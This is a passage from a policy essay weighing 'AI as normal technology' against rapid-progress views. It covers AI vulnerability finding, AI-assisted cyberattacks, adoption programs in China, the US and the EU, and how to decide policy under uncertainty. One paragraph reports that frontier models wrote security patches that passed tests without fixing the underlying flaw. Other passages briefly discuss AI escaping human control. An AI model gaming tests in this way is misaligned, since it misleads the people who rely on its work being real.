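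VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a worse picture. It counts 37,966 possible flaws and only 217 fixes, and finds that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws but just 15 fixes between early September and early November. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the 629 include repairs that maintainers published without replying to Anthropic. The larger count is therefore a better measure of repairs, but it still leaves almost nine in ten reported flaws open. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft quietly fixed in their own products.

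Too few people can check and repair the flaws that AI finds. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by hand. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) notes that the company has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. Those maintainers must then do the checking, and they may have even less time for it.

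By November, maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. They decided that 19 described no vulnerability and that the other six were low-severity. Cornelißen's own small project checks every flaw before reporting it. According to the project, maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. That is a good result, but checking this carefully takes time, which limits how many flaws a project can report.

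AI might do the repairs as well. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six complex vulnerabilities to fix. Both models rarely fixed a flaw completely. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or wrote code that passed the tests without fixing the cause. These flaws were difficult, and companies have since released better models, so automated repair may now work more often. If it became reliable, most of the backlog could disappear quickly.

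### AI-assisted attacks since September

Reports from three governments suggest that attackers have gained ground this autumn:

- Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to hosted ones (CyberScoop, November 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).
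- Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026). That is about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven in the spring. AI probably played a part in many of them.
- On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, December 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*).

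The British agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This strongly supports putting defenses where attacks happen, and the use of open models supports the critics' doubts about restricting access. AI companies could still do more to stop people reselling access to hosted models.

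Ordinary precautions might have stopped the attacks, but many victims had not taken them. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that advances in automated detection tend to favor defenders. In their 2026 essay they were more cautious, warning that AI might upset the balance and put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk. The autumn's reports fit the later warning better, because even if defenders have better tools in principle, those tools protect only the organizations that use them.

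### Derek Thompson's objection

A reader can accept that AI will change the economy slowly and still think the technology is unusually dangerous. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised the 2025 essay and thought its economic argument fit the evidence. In May, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable.

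He disagreed about safety. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he argued that past technologies are a poor guide because AI acquires dangerous abilities that even its developers don't expect. He thought this could justify a government stopping companies from selling some products.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that their safety argument depends on the offense-defense balance and on how well society prepares, and that they never based it on slow adoption, since attackers don't have to wait for organizations to change. They also doubt that using AI to find software flaws calls for extraordinary measures, because developers have already adjusted to tools that far outperform unaided people.

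Thompson is right to treat the economic and safety arguments separately. Slow adoption may even make AI more dangerous, because a hospital that takes years to introduce new software will probably also be slow to introduce new defenses. The reply is more convincing about unexpected abilities. If nobody can predict what a model will do, regulators can't know which models to restrict unless they hold back all of them for testing. Backups and recovery plans help against many unforeseen attacks, but they help much less against an engineered disease because they can't bring back people who die.

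### Short delays as adaptation buffers

Some supporters of resilience would also delay the spread of dangerous abilities. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that limits on AI's development and spread become less practical as more developers appear. They proposed supplementing those limits with adaptation, which reduces the harm from a given ability at a given level of use.

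Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, proposes a more specific version. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes the newest models from any fixed level of ability. Building the best model takes more and more computing power, so governments can monitor the few projects capable of it. But once one model has a dangerous ability, it soon becomes cheap to reproduce, so Toner, like Kapoor and Narayanan, rejects trying to keep that ability from terrorists forever.

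Toner wants governments to prepare for a dangerous AI ability before it spreads, during an interval she calls an adaptation buffer. The buffer starts when experts can clearly foresee the ability and ends when it is widely available. If testers see an ability coming six months before the first model has it, and open models acquire it four months after that, society has ten months to prepare. Better forecasts would start the buffer earlier, and delaying the release of open models would end it later.

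A government could use that time to help utilities improve their security and plan the recovery from a major cyberattack. Against biological threats, it could expand DNA screening and disease monitoring, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. It could do only some of this in ten months.

Project Glasswing is a partial test of the idea. Anthropic gave defenders early access in April, and after nearly seven months maintainers had fixed about 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A longer delay would have helped somewhat, but more people to fix the flaws would probably have helped more.

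Toner acknowledges that adaptation might fail, because a new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, or several threats might arrive within a few years. She limits the argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, since they expect stronger infrastructure and better cybersecurity to protect against misaligned AI too. Their claim is plausible for systems not much better than human hackers, but much less plausible for the superintelligence that worries their opponents.

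### Why governments spend too little on it

In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan blamed the neglect of resilience on the way American government works. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and fund them, agencies to cooperate, and local organizations to act on warnings. Decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions have made this difficult. By contrast, a president can act quickly and alone to restrict an AI company, and many people find it satisfying to put the burden on the companies that create the risk.

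This explanation is also a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's proposal. If the United States is bad at ordinary policymaking, a defense that relies on such policymaking may arrive too late. They accept that governments may then turn to more burdensome and less effective restrictions.

Progress has been slow even on measures that both sides support. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, audits or legal protection for safety researchers. The White House Accord has since added voluntary audits, and California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to report incidents. On biological risks, President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included rules for screening DNA orders, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

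Companies have paid for some of the work. Anthropic promised $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations for open-source security when it launched Glasswing, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026). The credits cover AI use but not maintainers' time. If Anthropic had divided the $4 million equally among the 680 projects to which it had reported flaws by November, each would have received about $5,900, perhaps enough to pay a skilled programmer for a few weeks.

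Public programs can cost far more. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving priority federal systems to post-quantum encryption would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. The estimate covers one kind of security upgrade for one government, and it excludes the hospitals, schools and local utilities that can least afford to protect themselves.

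## Adoption policy as an alternative to racing for the frontier

Benefiting from AI and defending against it are both difficult because thousands of separate organizations have to change how they work. Normal-technology critics think governments should help them make those changes instead of trying to keep their country's best models a few months ahead of a rival's. China, the United States and the European Union all now have adoption programs, but each is still investing in the frontier.

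### What a government can do about slow diffusion

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend public investment in "complements of automation", which become more valuable as automation spreads. Their examples include worker training and open government data. Companies spend too little on these because they can't keep the benefits to themselves. An employee who has learned to use AI may leave for a competitor, and a company that published a cleaned-up dataset would help its rivals as much as itself.

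A factory in Qingdao, China, illustrates the cost of preparing industrial data for AI. *China has a job for AI* (2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua, describes an AI system that writes instructions for the machines that make precision molds. Before the factory could use it, 80 people spent a year collecting and standardizing technical drawings. The factory's director says the system saves more than 3 million yuan (about $447,000) a year. If each team member cost 100,000 yuan, preparing the data cost 8 million yuan, which the savings would take over two and a half years to repay. But other moldmakers now use the system too, and each additional user spreads the cost further, which is a good argument for publicly funding some industrial datasets.

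Narayanan and Kapoor also want a more reliable electricity grid. A better grid would help companies both train and use models, so a government could justify the same power line under either strategy.

Normal-technology critics want regulators to avoid broad categories. A rule that treated all AI in insurance as high-risk would cover a program that only reads scanned forms. A rule that recognized only human and fully automated decisions would discourage arrangements in between, such as Utah's plan for physicians to check a monthly sample of AI prescriptions. Some new rules could encourage adoption. News publishers distrust AI companies and have little bargaining power, so they limit how much of their content chatbots can use. If a regulator required and supervised negotiations, publishers might get better terms and chatbots might get better sources.

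Kapoor and colleagues also want faster clinical trials, though the institutions involved are harder to reform. Britain's RECOVERY trial showed in 2020 how much time better organization can save. It compared several COVID-19 treatments at once in ordinary hospitals, with simple paperwork and a shared control group. In about 100 days, the researchers found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among seriously ill patients. But they had plenty of patients and needed to follow them for only 28 days to get the main result. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia would still take years, however well organized.

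### Electronic signatures and drones

Narayanan and Kapoor give two American examples of regulation that sped up adoption. One is the ESIGN Act of 2000, which stopped courts from rejecting a contract or signature solely because it was electronic. The act didn't require any particular technology, so a typed name or a click could count. Narayanan and Kapoor credit it with building trust in digital transactions and promoting online commerce.

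Online sales rose from about 1% of American retail sales in 2000 to about 16% in 2024, but the law explains only part of that rise. Shoppers were already buying books online without it, and faster internet connections and better delivery mattered a great deal. The law probably mattered more for loans, leases and other documents that people used to sign on paper, but even there habits changed slowly. DocuSign, a leading provider of electronic signatures, had one of its fastest years of growth in 2020, two decades after the law removed the main legal obstacle. Its revenue rose by 49% that year, when the pandemic kept people from meeting.

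The European Union's experience suggests that the details of such a law matter. Its 1999 directive on electronic signatures gave the strongest legal status to signatures that used approved certificates and secure devices. These were more trustworthy but less convenient, and the European Commission found in 2006 that few people had adopted them.

The drone case allows a clearer before-and-after comparison. Until August 2016, an American company generally needed an individual exemption and a licensed aircraft pilot to fly a small drone commercially. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had granted more than 5,000 exemptions in about two years. Its new rules let anyone who passed a written test fly commercially within certain limits, such as staying below 400 feet and keeping the drone in sight. By mid-2018, the agency had certified more than 100,000 drone pilots.

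Drones were also getting cheaper and better, but such a sudden increase would have been impossible under the old procedure. The rise in registered drones, which Narayanan and Kapoor also cite, is weaker evidence because the FAA only began requiring owners to register in December 2015. Narayanan and Kapoor present the case as an example of regulation clearing up uncertainty about liability, but the 2016 rules explained how to fly legally and did not settle who pays when a drone damages something. The rules are therefore a better precedent for licensing AI systems than for deciding who is liable for an AI's mistakes. They also did not generally allow flights beyond the pilot's sight, which held back uses such as long-distance delivery. The FAA did not propose general rules for those flights until August 2025.

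### China's AI Plus initiative

China has the most ambitious adoption targets. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a policy from China's cabinet, the State Council, calls for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Smart devices include AI-powered phones, computers and cars, so China could get much of the way to these targets as people replace their old devices, even if they hardly use the AI.

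The policy's instruments are more promising than its targets. They include shared datasets, AI training for workers, government purchasing, and pilot bases where companies can test applications before installing them. The policy also directs officials to tolerate some failed experiments. A related manufacturing plan, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research center), provides for 1,000 benchmark enterprises. The State Council promises financial support but names no total.

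Official figures for AI adoption in China are hard to reconcile. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) quotes the national planning agency's figure of more than 80% for AI penetration in key industries. Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reports an industry ministry official's figure of just over 30% of larger manufacturers. The planning agency did not explain its measure. It may have counted industries in which some companies use AI, which would make 80% much easier to reach. The 30% figure is more informative because it counts firms, though a firm with one AI camera on its production line could qualify.

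There is less evidence about results. Xinhua's *대기업 3분의 1 이상 도입...中 제조업에 부는 AI 바람* (2026), a Korean-language article, cites an International Labour Organization report that production efficiency rose by 20% to 30% at some Chinese manufacturers after they adopted AI. These could easily be the manufacturers with the best results, and the figures don't separate the effect of government policy from that of AI itself.

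Yang Chao, a researcher at a State Council institute, supports the diffusion argument in China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). Yang thinks data, reliability, cost and the variety of production lines hold back AI in manufacturing more than the limits of the models do. The Qingdao factory had such problems when it first used its AI system, which made a part 0.2 millimeters too large because it had not checked one drawing against another. Engineers added an automatic check, which was cheaper than waiting for a better model.

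China is still pursuing better models. The State Council also supports new AI chips, very large computing clusters and research into how models work. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that Chinese policymakers concentrate on efficiency and adoption, while companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about achieving AGI. China is therefore pursuing AI Plus alongside frontier work, even if AI Plus gets more of the government's attention.

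### The American and European plans

The White House published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", in July 2025. Digital Watch's *AI race shows diverging paths for China and the US* notes that the plan frames AI as a race with a single winner. Yet the plan also describes slow adoption, especially in large, established organizations, as a bigger bottleneck than a shortage of models or applications. It recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test AI under relaxed rules, sector-specific standards, and retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI. It also proposes giving federal employees access to leading models if their work could benefit. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1.

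These measures accompany faster permits for data centers, fewer restrictions on developers and stricter enforcement of chip controls, so they add to the race. The plan had no dedicated budget and set no numerical target for adoption. Even with a target, it would be hard to measure progress or tell whether a training program had made a difference, because estimates of AI use vary widely. According to CSIS, Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI. But a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025.

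The EU started from a lower level of AI adoption. When the European Commission published its *Apply AI Strategy* in October 2025, its latest figure was that 13.5% of European businesses used AI. The Commission assigned about €1 billion from existing programs to the strategy. It is turning more than 250 local centers that advise small firms on digital technology into "Experience Centres for AI". It also plans an AI Skills Academy and a collection of reusable tools for public agencies.

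European adoption has risen quickly, but the strategy explains little of the increase so far. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20% of businesses used AI in 2025. Most of that increase must have come before the strategy, which the Commission adopted only in October of that year. In Finland, the share rose by 17 percentage points in a year to 55% in spring 2026, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). The Finnish figures cover the strategy's first months, but 85% of Finnish firms also use cloud services, which make AI much easier to install. The European Commission's *Commission hosts Apply AI Summit to boost Europe's AI innovation and uptake*, which marked the strategy's first anniversary, announced a summit and prizes for start-ups but gave no adoption results.

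The EU's target is also easy to meet without AI. The EU wants at least 75% of businesses to use AI, cloud computing or big data by 2030, according to Teraz.sk's *Eurobarometer ukázal častejšie využívanie AI v podnikoch v EÚ* (2026). Finland would already meet that threshold even if none of its firms used AI.

The European strategy also aims to make Europe less dependent on foreign companies, and this may conflict with adoption. The Commission wants its advice centers to promote European AI products, but a small manufacturer that needs impartial advice may be better off with an American or Chinese model. Still, Anthropic's worldwide shutdown of two models in June showed that dependence on foreign companies is a real risk. Europe may reasonably accept slightly worse tools in exchange for a more secure supply, though it should recognize that this hinders adoption.

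Europe is also trying to reach the frontier. The European Commission plans a Frontier AI Initiative and says progress in AI is leading toward AGI, which it defines as AI that can do any cognitive task people can. In November 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of seven "gigafactories", or large AI computing centers, costing about €30 billion (Xinhua, November 2026, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness*). That is about 30 times the adoption strategy's funding, although companies can also use such centers to run AI applications.

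| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main adoption measures | Pilot bases, datasets, training, procurement | Sandboxes, retraining, AI for federal staff | Advice centers, training, public-sector tools |
| Money for adoption | No total named | No separate budget | About €1 billion |
| Target | Over 90% for smart devices and agents by 2030 | None | 75% of firms using AI, cloud or big data by 2030 |
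| Reported use | Just over 30% of larger manufacturers in 2026 | 26% or 55% of working-age people in 2025 | 20% of firms in 2025 |
| Frontier work | Chips, computing clusters, model research | Data centers, lighter rules, chip controls | Frontier AI Initiative, gigafactories |

Private spending is much larger than any of these adoption budgets. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba plans to spend just over $53 billion over three years. Much of the American money pays for computers that serve customers, so it supports adoption as well as the frontier. A government that favors adoption doesn't have to stop this investment, and an amount equal to 1% of the $650 billion could pay for a great deal of training in how to use AI.

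### Whether advice and training work

None of the three programs is old enough for a good evaluation, so the best evidence comes from earlier technologies. Michela Giorcelli's *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (2019) studied Italian companies under the Marshall Plan, the American aid program for postwar Europe. Some companies sent managers to American factories for training, and others received modern American machines. An unexpected budget cut excluded some eligible firms, which provided a good comparison group. The management training improved sales and productivity for at least 15 years, while the benefits of the machines faded sooner. Firms that had both gained the most. This is a reason for AI adoption programs to fund management training as well as subsidize software.

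Experts can also help firms directly. *Does Management Matter?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized experiment that gave Indian textile plants months of free management consulting. Their productivity rose by 17% in the first year. *Evaluating the Impact of Manufacturing Extension on Productivity Growth* (Ron Jarmin, 1999) examines a program closer to the EU's advice centers. American manufacturers that used publicly supported advisers had 3.4% to 16% more growth in labor productivity over five years than similar firms that didn't. But the advised firms had chosen to seek help, so they may already have been more eager to improve. The Indian experiment avoids that problem but involved only 28 plants and far more intensive help than a typical advice center can offer.

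The evidence on training for workers is mixed. A large randomized evaluation of American federal job programs found that access to funding for training did not raise earnings within 30 months, while more help from counselors did. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) found better results for programs that train people for jobs in particular industries. Participants' earnings rose substantially and stayed higher, but these programs screened applicants carefully and gave participants a lot of support. A short online AI course for everyone would be much cheaper, but there is little reason to expect the same results from it.

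Evidence about AI itself mostly concerns whether adoption is worthwhile. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, Colajanni (2026) finds that European businesses that use AI tend to have higher labor productivity, especially when they use it for image recognition and process automation. But this may be because more productive businesses are better able to afford AI. Even if AI caused the whole difference, a subsidy might attract firms that had not adopted AI because they expected to gain little from it.

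### When adoption becomes a race

Governments can race to adopt AI, as they race to build it. *Apply AI Strategy* (2026), a statement by the EU advisory body EESC, urges faster deployment in "a global AI race driven by speed and scale". A reckless adoption race would meet Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition of an arms race.

Adoption targets make superficial projects more likely, because officials can meet the targets while achieving very little. Ding had already noticed Chinese hospitals using DeepSeek for publicity. In other Chinese industries, local governments have subsidized so many competing companies that profits suffered. CSIS reports that total profits in the electric vehicle industry fell by 33% from 2017 to 2024. According to Xinhua, the Chinese economist Zhu Keli advises starting AI adoption in mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics, where gains are easy to measure, and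 moving more steadily in schools and hospitals.

An adoption race is still probably less dangerous than a race for superintelligence. More efficient factories wouldn't let a rival disarm a country overnight, and most accidents in a badly run public service harm the country that runs it. But widespread adoption gives attackers more systems to exploit, so a program that pays for AI but not for security could weaken a country.

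### Public services that adopt AI too fast or too slowly

New York City launched a chatbot in 2023 to answer business owners' questions. Journalists reported the next year that it had told employers they could take some of their workers' tips and landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, both illegal in the city. Narayanan and Kapoor blame inadequate testing. City lawyers already knew the correct answers, so they could have found many such errors before the launch by asking the chatbot about the laws businesses most often break. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider many uses of AI by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, dubious.

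Agencies can also adopt AI too slowly. Tax and welfare rules are so complicated that people already ask commercial chatbots about them, and the companies that run those chatbots answer to customers and shareholders, not voters. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who thinks American agencies have a "procedure fetish" and lose public trust by performing badly while following every procedure. A sensible agency might start with a chatbot that only finds and quotes official guidance, since users would notice its mistakes more easily.

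### Who gains from adoption

Large firms adopt AI sooner. In Finland, 83% of firms with at least 100 employees use it, compared with 55% of all firms surveyed, and Colajanni finds that smaller firms lag in every European country studied. In a European survey, 42% of small and medium-sized firms used AI or automated management systems, but most of them called their use limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). If a government subsidized all AI purchases, much of the money would go to large companies that were going to buy AI anyway, so advice centers for small firms are better targeted.

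Workers also gain unequally. Eurostat finds that 40% of people in the EU lack basic digital skills, and these people are the least likely to benefit from a course that assumes those skills. Narayanan and Kapoor note that copywriters and translators have already lost many jobs to AI, and they call for stronger safety nets and for taxes on AI companies to help fund the arts and journalism. Such measures could also support adoption, since workers who expect to lose their livelihoods have good reason to resist it. However, a tax on each use of AI would discourage adoption more than a tax on AI companies' profits.

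### If the frontier decides everything

People who expect rapid gains in AI have the more basic objection that if superintelligence is a few years away, it may train workers and reorganize firms itself, and a ten-year plan to improve skills would be mostly wasted.

A simple calculation shows why better models don't automatically make adoption policy less useful. A country's gain in output is roughly the share of its economy that uses AI well, multiplied by the average gain in that part of the economy:

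| Share of the economy that uses AI well | Average gain of 5% | Average gain of 10% | Average gain of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 40% | 2% | 4% | 20% |

Doubling the share doubles the total gain in every column. A program that did this would add one percentage point to output with present-day models, but ten points with models that raised output by 50% wherever firms used them. Much better AI could therefore make adoption policy more valuable.

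A country can import better models more easily than it can import a reorganized economy. If open models trail the frontier by three months to a year, a follower gets better models whether or not it builds the best ones, but it has to do most of the reorganizing itself. This is the strongest economic reason to favor adoption over racing, and it depends on rivals continuing to publish or sell good models.

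The calculation fails if AI removes the obstacles to adoption by itself, because both countries would soon have high adoption and the one with better models would be ahead. It also doesn't cover secret codebreaking, so a government that puts adoption first still needs a separate plan for its codes and networks.

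## Choosing policy while the disagreement lasts

Worker training and a more reliable electricity grid will be useful however fast AI advances. Deciding what to do about open models is harder, because a policy that works well if AI is a normal technology could be dangerous if superintelligence is near.

### Why splitting the difference may not work

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the two possible futures call for opposite policies. Open models and competition spread power but could make a superintelligence harder to control, while central control has the opposite effects.

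A compromise between the two sides' policies could combine the disadvantages of both. Suppose a government lets only half of all developers publish their models' weights. If one of them publishes a dangerous model, anyone can download it, so the partial ban would give much less than half the protection of a full ban, and it would still reduce competition.

The AI Futures Project calls this dilemma a strawman. It doesn't want to ban open models while leaving corporate AI alone, and it expects the companies' models to become dangerous long before open ones do. It would rather regulate large companies, or have the United States and China both agree to slow down. These measures could limit concentrated power as well as misalignment, which removes much of the conflict while open models stay well behind. But open models trail by only three months to a year, so a government that restricted only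 the leading companies would soon have to decide whether to restrict open models too.

The AI Futures Project also doubts that spreading AI widely helps governments deal with surprises. It argues that a government wanting to tighten sanctions on terrorist groups after an attack could do so more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. This example shows that a concentrated industry is easier to command, but resilience matters most when commands fail, for instance after someone has stolen a model.

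In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people who mix the two worldviews risk ending up with an inconsistent "hodgepodge". They added that if their own view is wrong, it is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. That is a good reason to hedge. Someone can consistently hold one worldview and still support policies that guard against the other being right, just as a homeowner can expect no fire and still buy insurance.

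### Deciding without numerical risk estimates

Many people who worry about AI catastrophe estimate its probability, multiply by the harm, and compare the result with the cost of preventing it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method because they think the probabilities have no sound basis. A car insurer can count past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards in the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so their estimates are personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

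The other inputs to the calculation are uncertain too. Restricting AI might make a catastrophe more likely, so people disagree even about whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. People also value outcomes differently. Someone who counts every life that might exist in the future may consider extinction almost infinitely bad, and that value would outweigh everything else in the calculation.

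Recent forecasts of AI progress give some support to this distrust. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. But since most of the errors were underestimates, they are no reason to assume that progress will be slow. The forecasts were also about what AI can do, which is easier to predict than whether it will cause a catastrophe.

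Narayanan and Kapoor would instead judge a policy by its robustness, its justification and the evidence it produces. A robust policy helps, or at least does no harm, even if its main assumptions turn out to be wrong. Legal protection for whistleblowers is one example, because it helps whether the danger is a rogue superintelligence or an ordinary faulty product.

Kapoor and Narayanan's requirement of justification is a rule against limiting freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs. They say many scholars opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill because its supporters took such beliefs for granted. In their 2026 essay, they describe how Senator Dianne Feinstein responded to the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing by proposing to make it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime, a limit that is much easier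 to justify to someone who doubts that the instructions themselves are dangerous.

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to address bias, even though rules against biased AI also restrict freedom on the basis of contested beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people have documented biased decisions, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence. That answer is reasonable, but it makes their principle partly a preference for acting on harms that have already happened, which is a poor rule for a harm that could be irreversible.

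They also want governments to consider how much each policy would reveal about AI's risks. Publishing a model lets outsiders study it, while keeping it on a company's servers makes it easier to see how people misuse it. Governments could fund research on how attackers use AI in practice, or pay researchers with opposing views to design studies together. The two sides disagree about which research is neglected. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety research focuses too much on dangerous capabilities, but the AI Futures Project estimates that conference papers on subjects such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one.

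### Speculative risk and the asteroid

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already either on course to hit Earth or not, and astronomers soon settled the question with more precise measurements. By contrast, if an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war over the next decade at 10%, more observation probably won't settle whether war will happen, because that depends on events that haven't happened yet.

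The AI Futures Project considers the distinction between nuclear risk and AI risk incoherent. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would put the risk of nuclear war at 0% or 100%, just as they would for an AI catastrophe. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will erode social trust, although nobody knows whether it will. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI catastrophe is harder to estimate than nuclear war, but thinks the difference is one of degree.

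The distinction is still useful because it identifies risks that a government can learn more about, but it doesn't make those risks smaller. If a government has to decide today, a 2% chance from ignorance deserves as much weight as a 2% chance from luck. The difference matters only if the government can wait for better evidence. Astronomers had seven years to track the asteroid YR4 and, if necessary, try to deflect it. If AI began improving itself within a year or two, the evidence might arrive too late to use.

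The AI Futures Project mainly objects that Narayanan and Kapoor's approach amounts to acting as if AI were safe because nobody can prove it is dangerous. Its comparison with early reactions to COVID-19 made the same point. A government has to adopt some policy, and any policy is a bet on how AI will develop.

### A worked example

A table can show how large such a bet is. Suppose a government must choose among three policies:

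- Race and restrict: it backs a few leading laboratories, bans open models and tries to hold rivals back.
- Resilience and adoption: it strengthens defenses, helps organizations use AI and leaves open models alone.
- Mix with triggers: it does most of the second policy, briefly delays the release of the most dangerous models, and prepares strict controls that take effect if independent testers find, say, that AI has made AI research four times faster.

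The scores below are illustrative. Higher scores are better, and the last three columns give the average score if the chance of rapid gains is 10%, 50% or 80%.

| Policy | AI is normal | Gains are rapid | 10% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and restrict | 40 | 60 | 42 | 50 | 56 |
| Resilience and adoption | 80 | 10 | 73 | 45 | 24 |
| Mix with triggers | 70 | 45 | 67.5 | 57.5 | 50 |

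If p is the probability of rapid gains, the average scores are:

- Race and restrict: 40 + 20p
- Resilience and adoption: 80 − 70p
- Mix with triggers: 70 − 25p

Resilience and adoption is the best choice until p, the chance of rapid gains, reaches 22%, where 80 − 70p equals 70 − 25p. The mix is best from 22% to 67%, and racing is best above 67%. A government that chose resilience and adoption would therefore be betting that p is below 22%, even if it declined to state a probability.

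The result depends heavily on whether the triggers work. If the government noticed the warning signs too late half the time, and in those cases did no better than under resilience and adoption, the mix would score 27.5 in the rapid world and be the best choice only between 36% and 48%. If the triggers worked less than about 36% of the time, the mix would never be best.

The case for racing is even more sensitive to racing's score in the rapid world. The score of 60 depends on the leading country keeping control of its AI and using its lead well. If racing made losing control likely enough to reduce this score below 45, racing would never be the best choice, even if rapid gains were certain. This is roughly why the AI Futures Project opposes a race even though it expects very fast progress.

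The example also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of such calculations. If resilience and adoption led to a catastrophe in the rapid world and scored −1,000 there, with the other scores unchanged, the mix would become the better choice once the probability of the rapid world reached just under 1%. Two people who agreed on every probability could therefore choose different policies because one of them considered extinction much worse.

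A government can also choose without probabilities by comparing how much it could regret each policy, measured as the gap between that policy's score and the best score available in the same world. The gap reaches 40 points for racing and 50 for resilience and adoption, but never exceeds 15 for the mix. The mix's lowest score is also higher than the lowest score of either other policy. This approach is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of robustness, and their advice resembles the mix, since they recommend supporting open models cautiously while preparing to change course. But someone still has to decide which worlds are plausible enough to put in the table, and that requires some judgment about probability.

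### Triggers that a government could use

In *Radical Optionality*, the research institute LawAI argues for "optionality", or preparing governments to respond to a broad range of scenarios. It assumes that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, that what such AI could do is highly uncertain, and that some government oversight will eventually be needed. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the first assumption without expecting transformative AI that soon, because they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong. LawAI adds that waiting for the uncertainty to clear has its own risks.

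A trigger needs a measurement that both sides trust. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a system for testing AI agents, into an early warning system for when agents could begin to have transformative effects. But they think such abilities are necessary but not always sufficient for large effects, so the two sides might still disagree about what to do when an agent passed the test. A government would need to decide on the response in advance.

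A policy that restricts AI would also need a way to relax the controls later. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that emergency restrictions could become a permanent expansion of government power, since AI won't be the last digital technology with dangerous uses. An expiry date would reduce this risk, because the controls would lapse unless legislators renewed them.

### What both sides have agreed in writing

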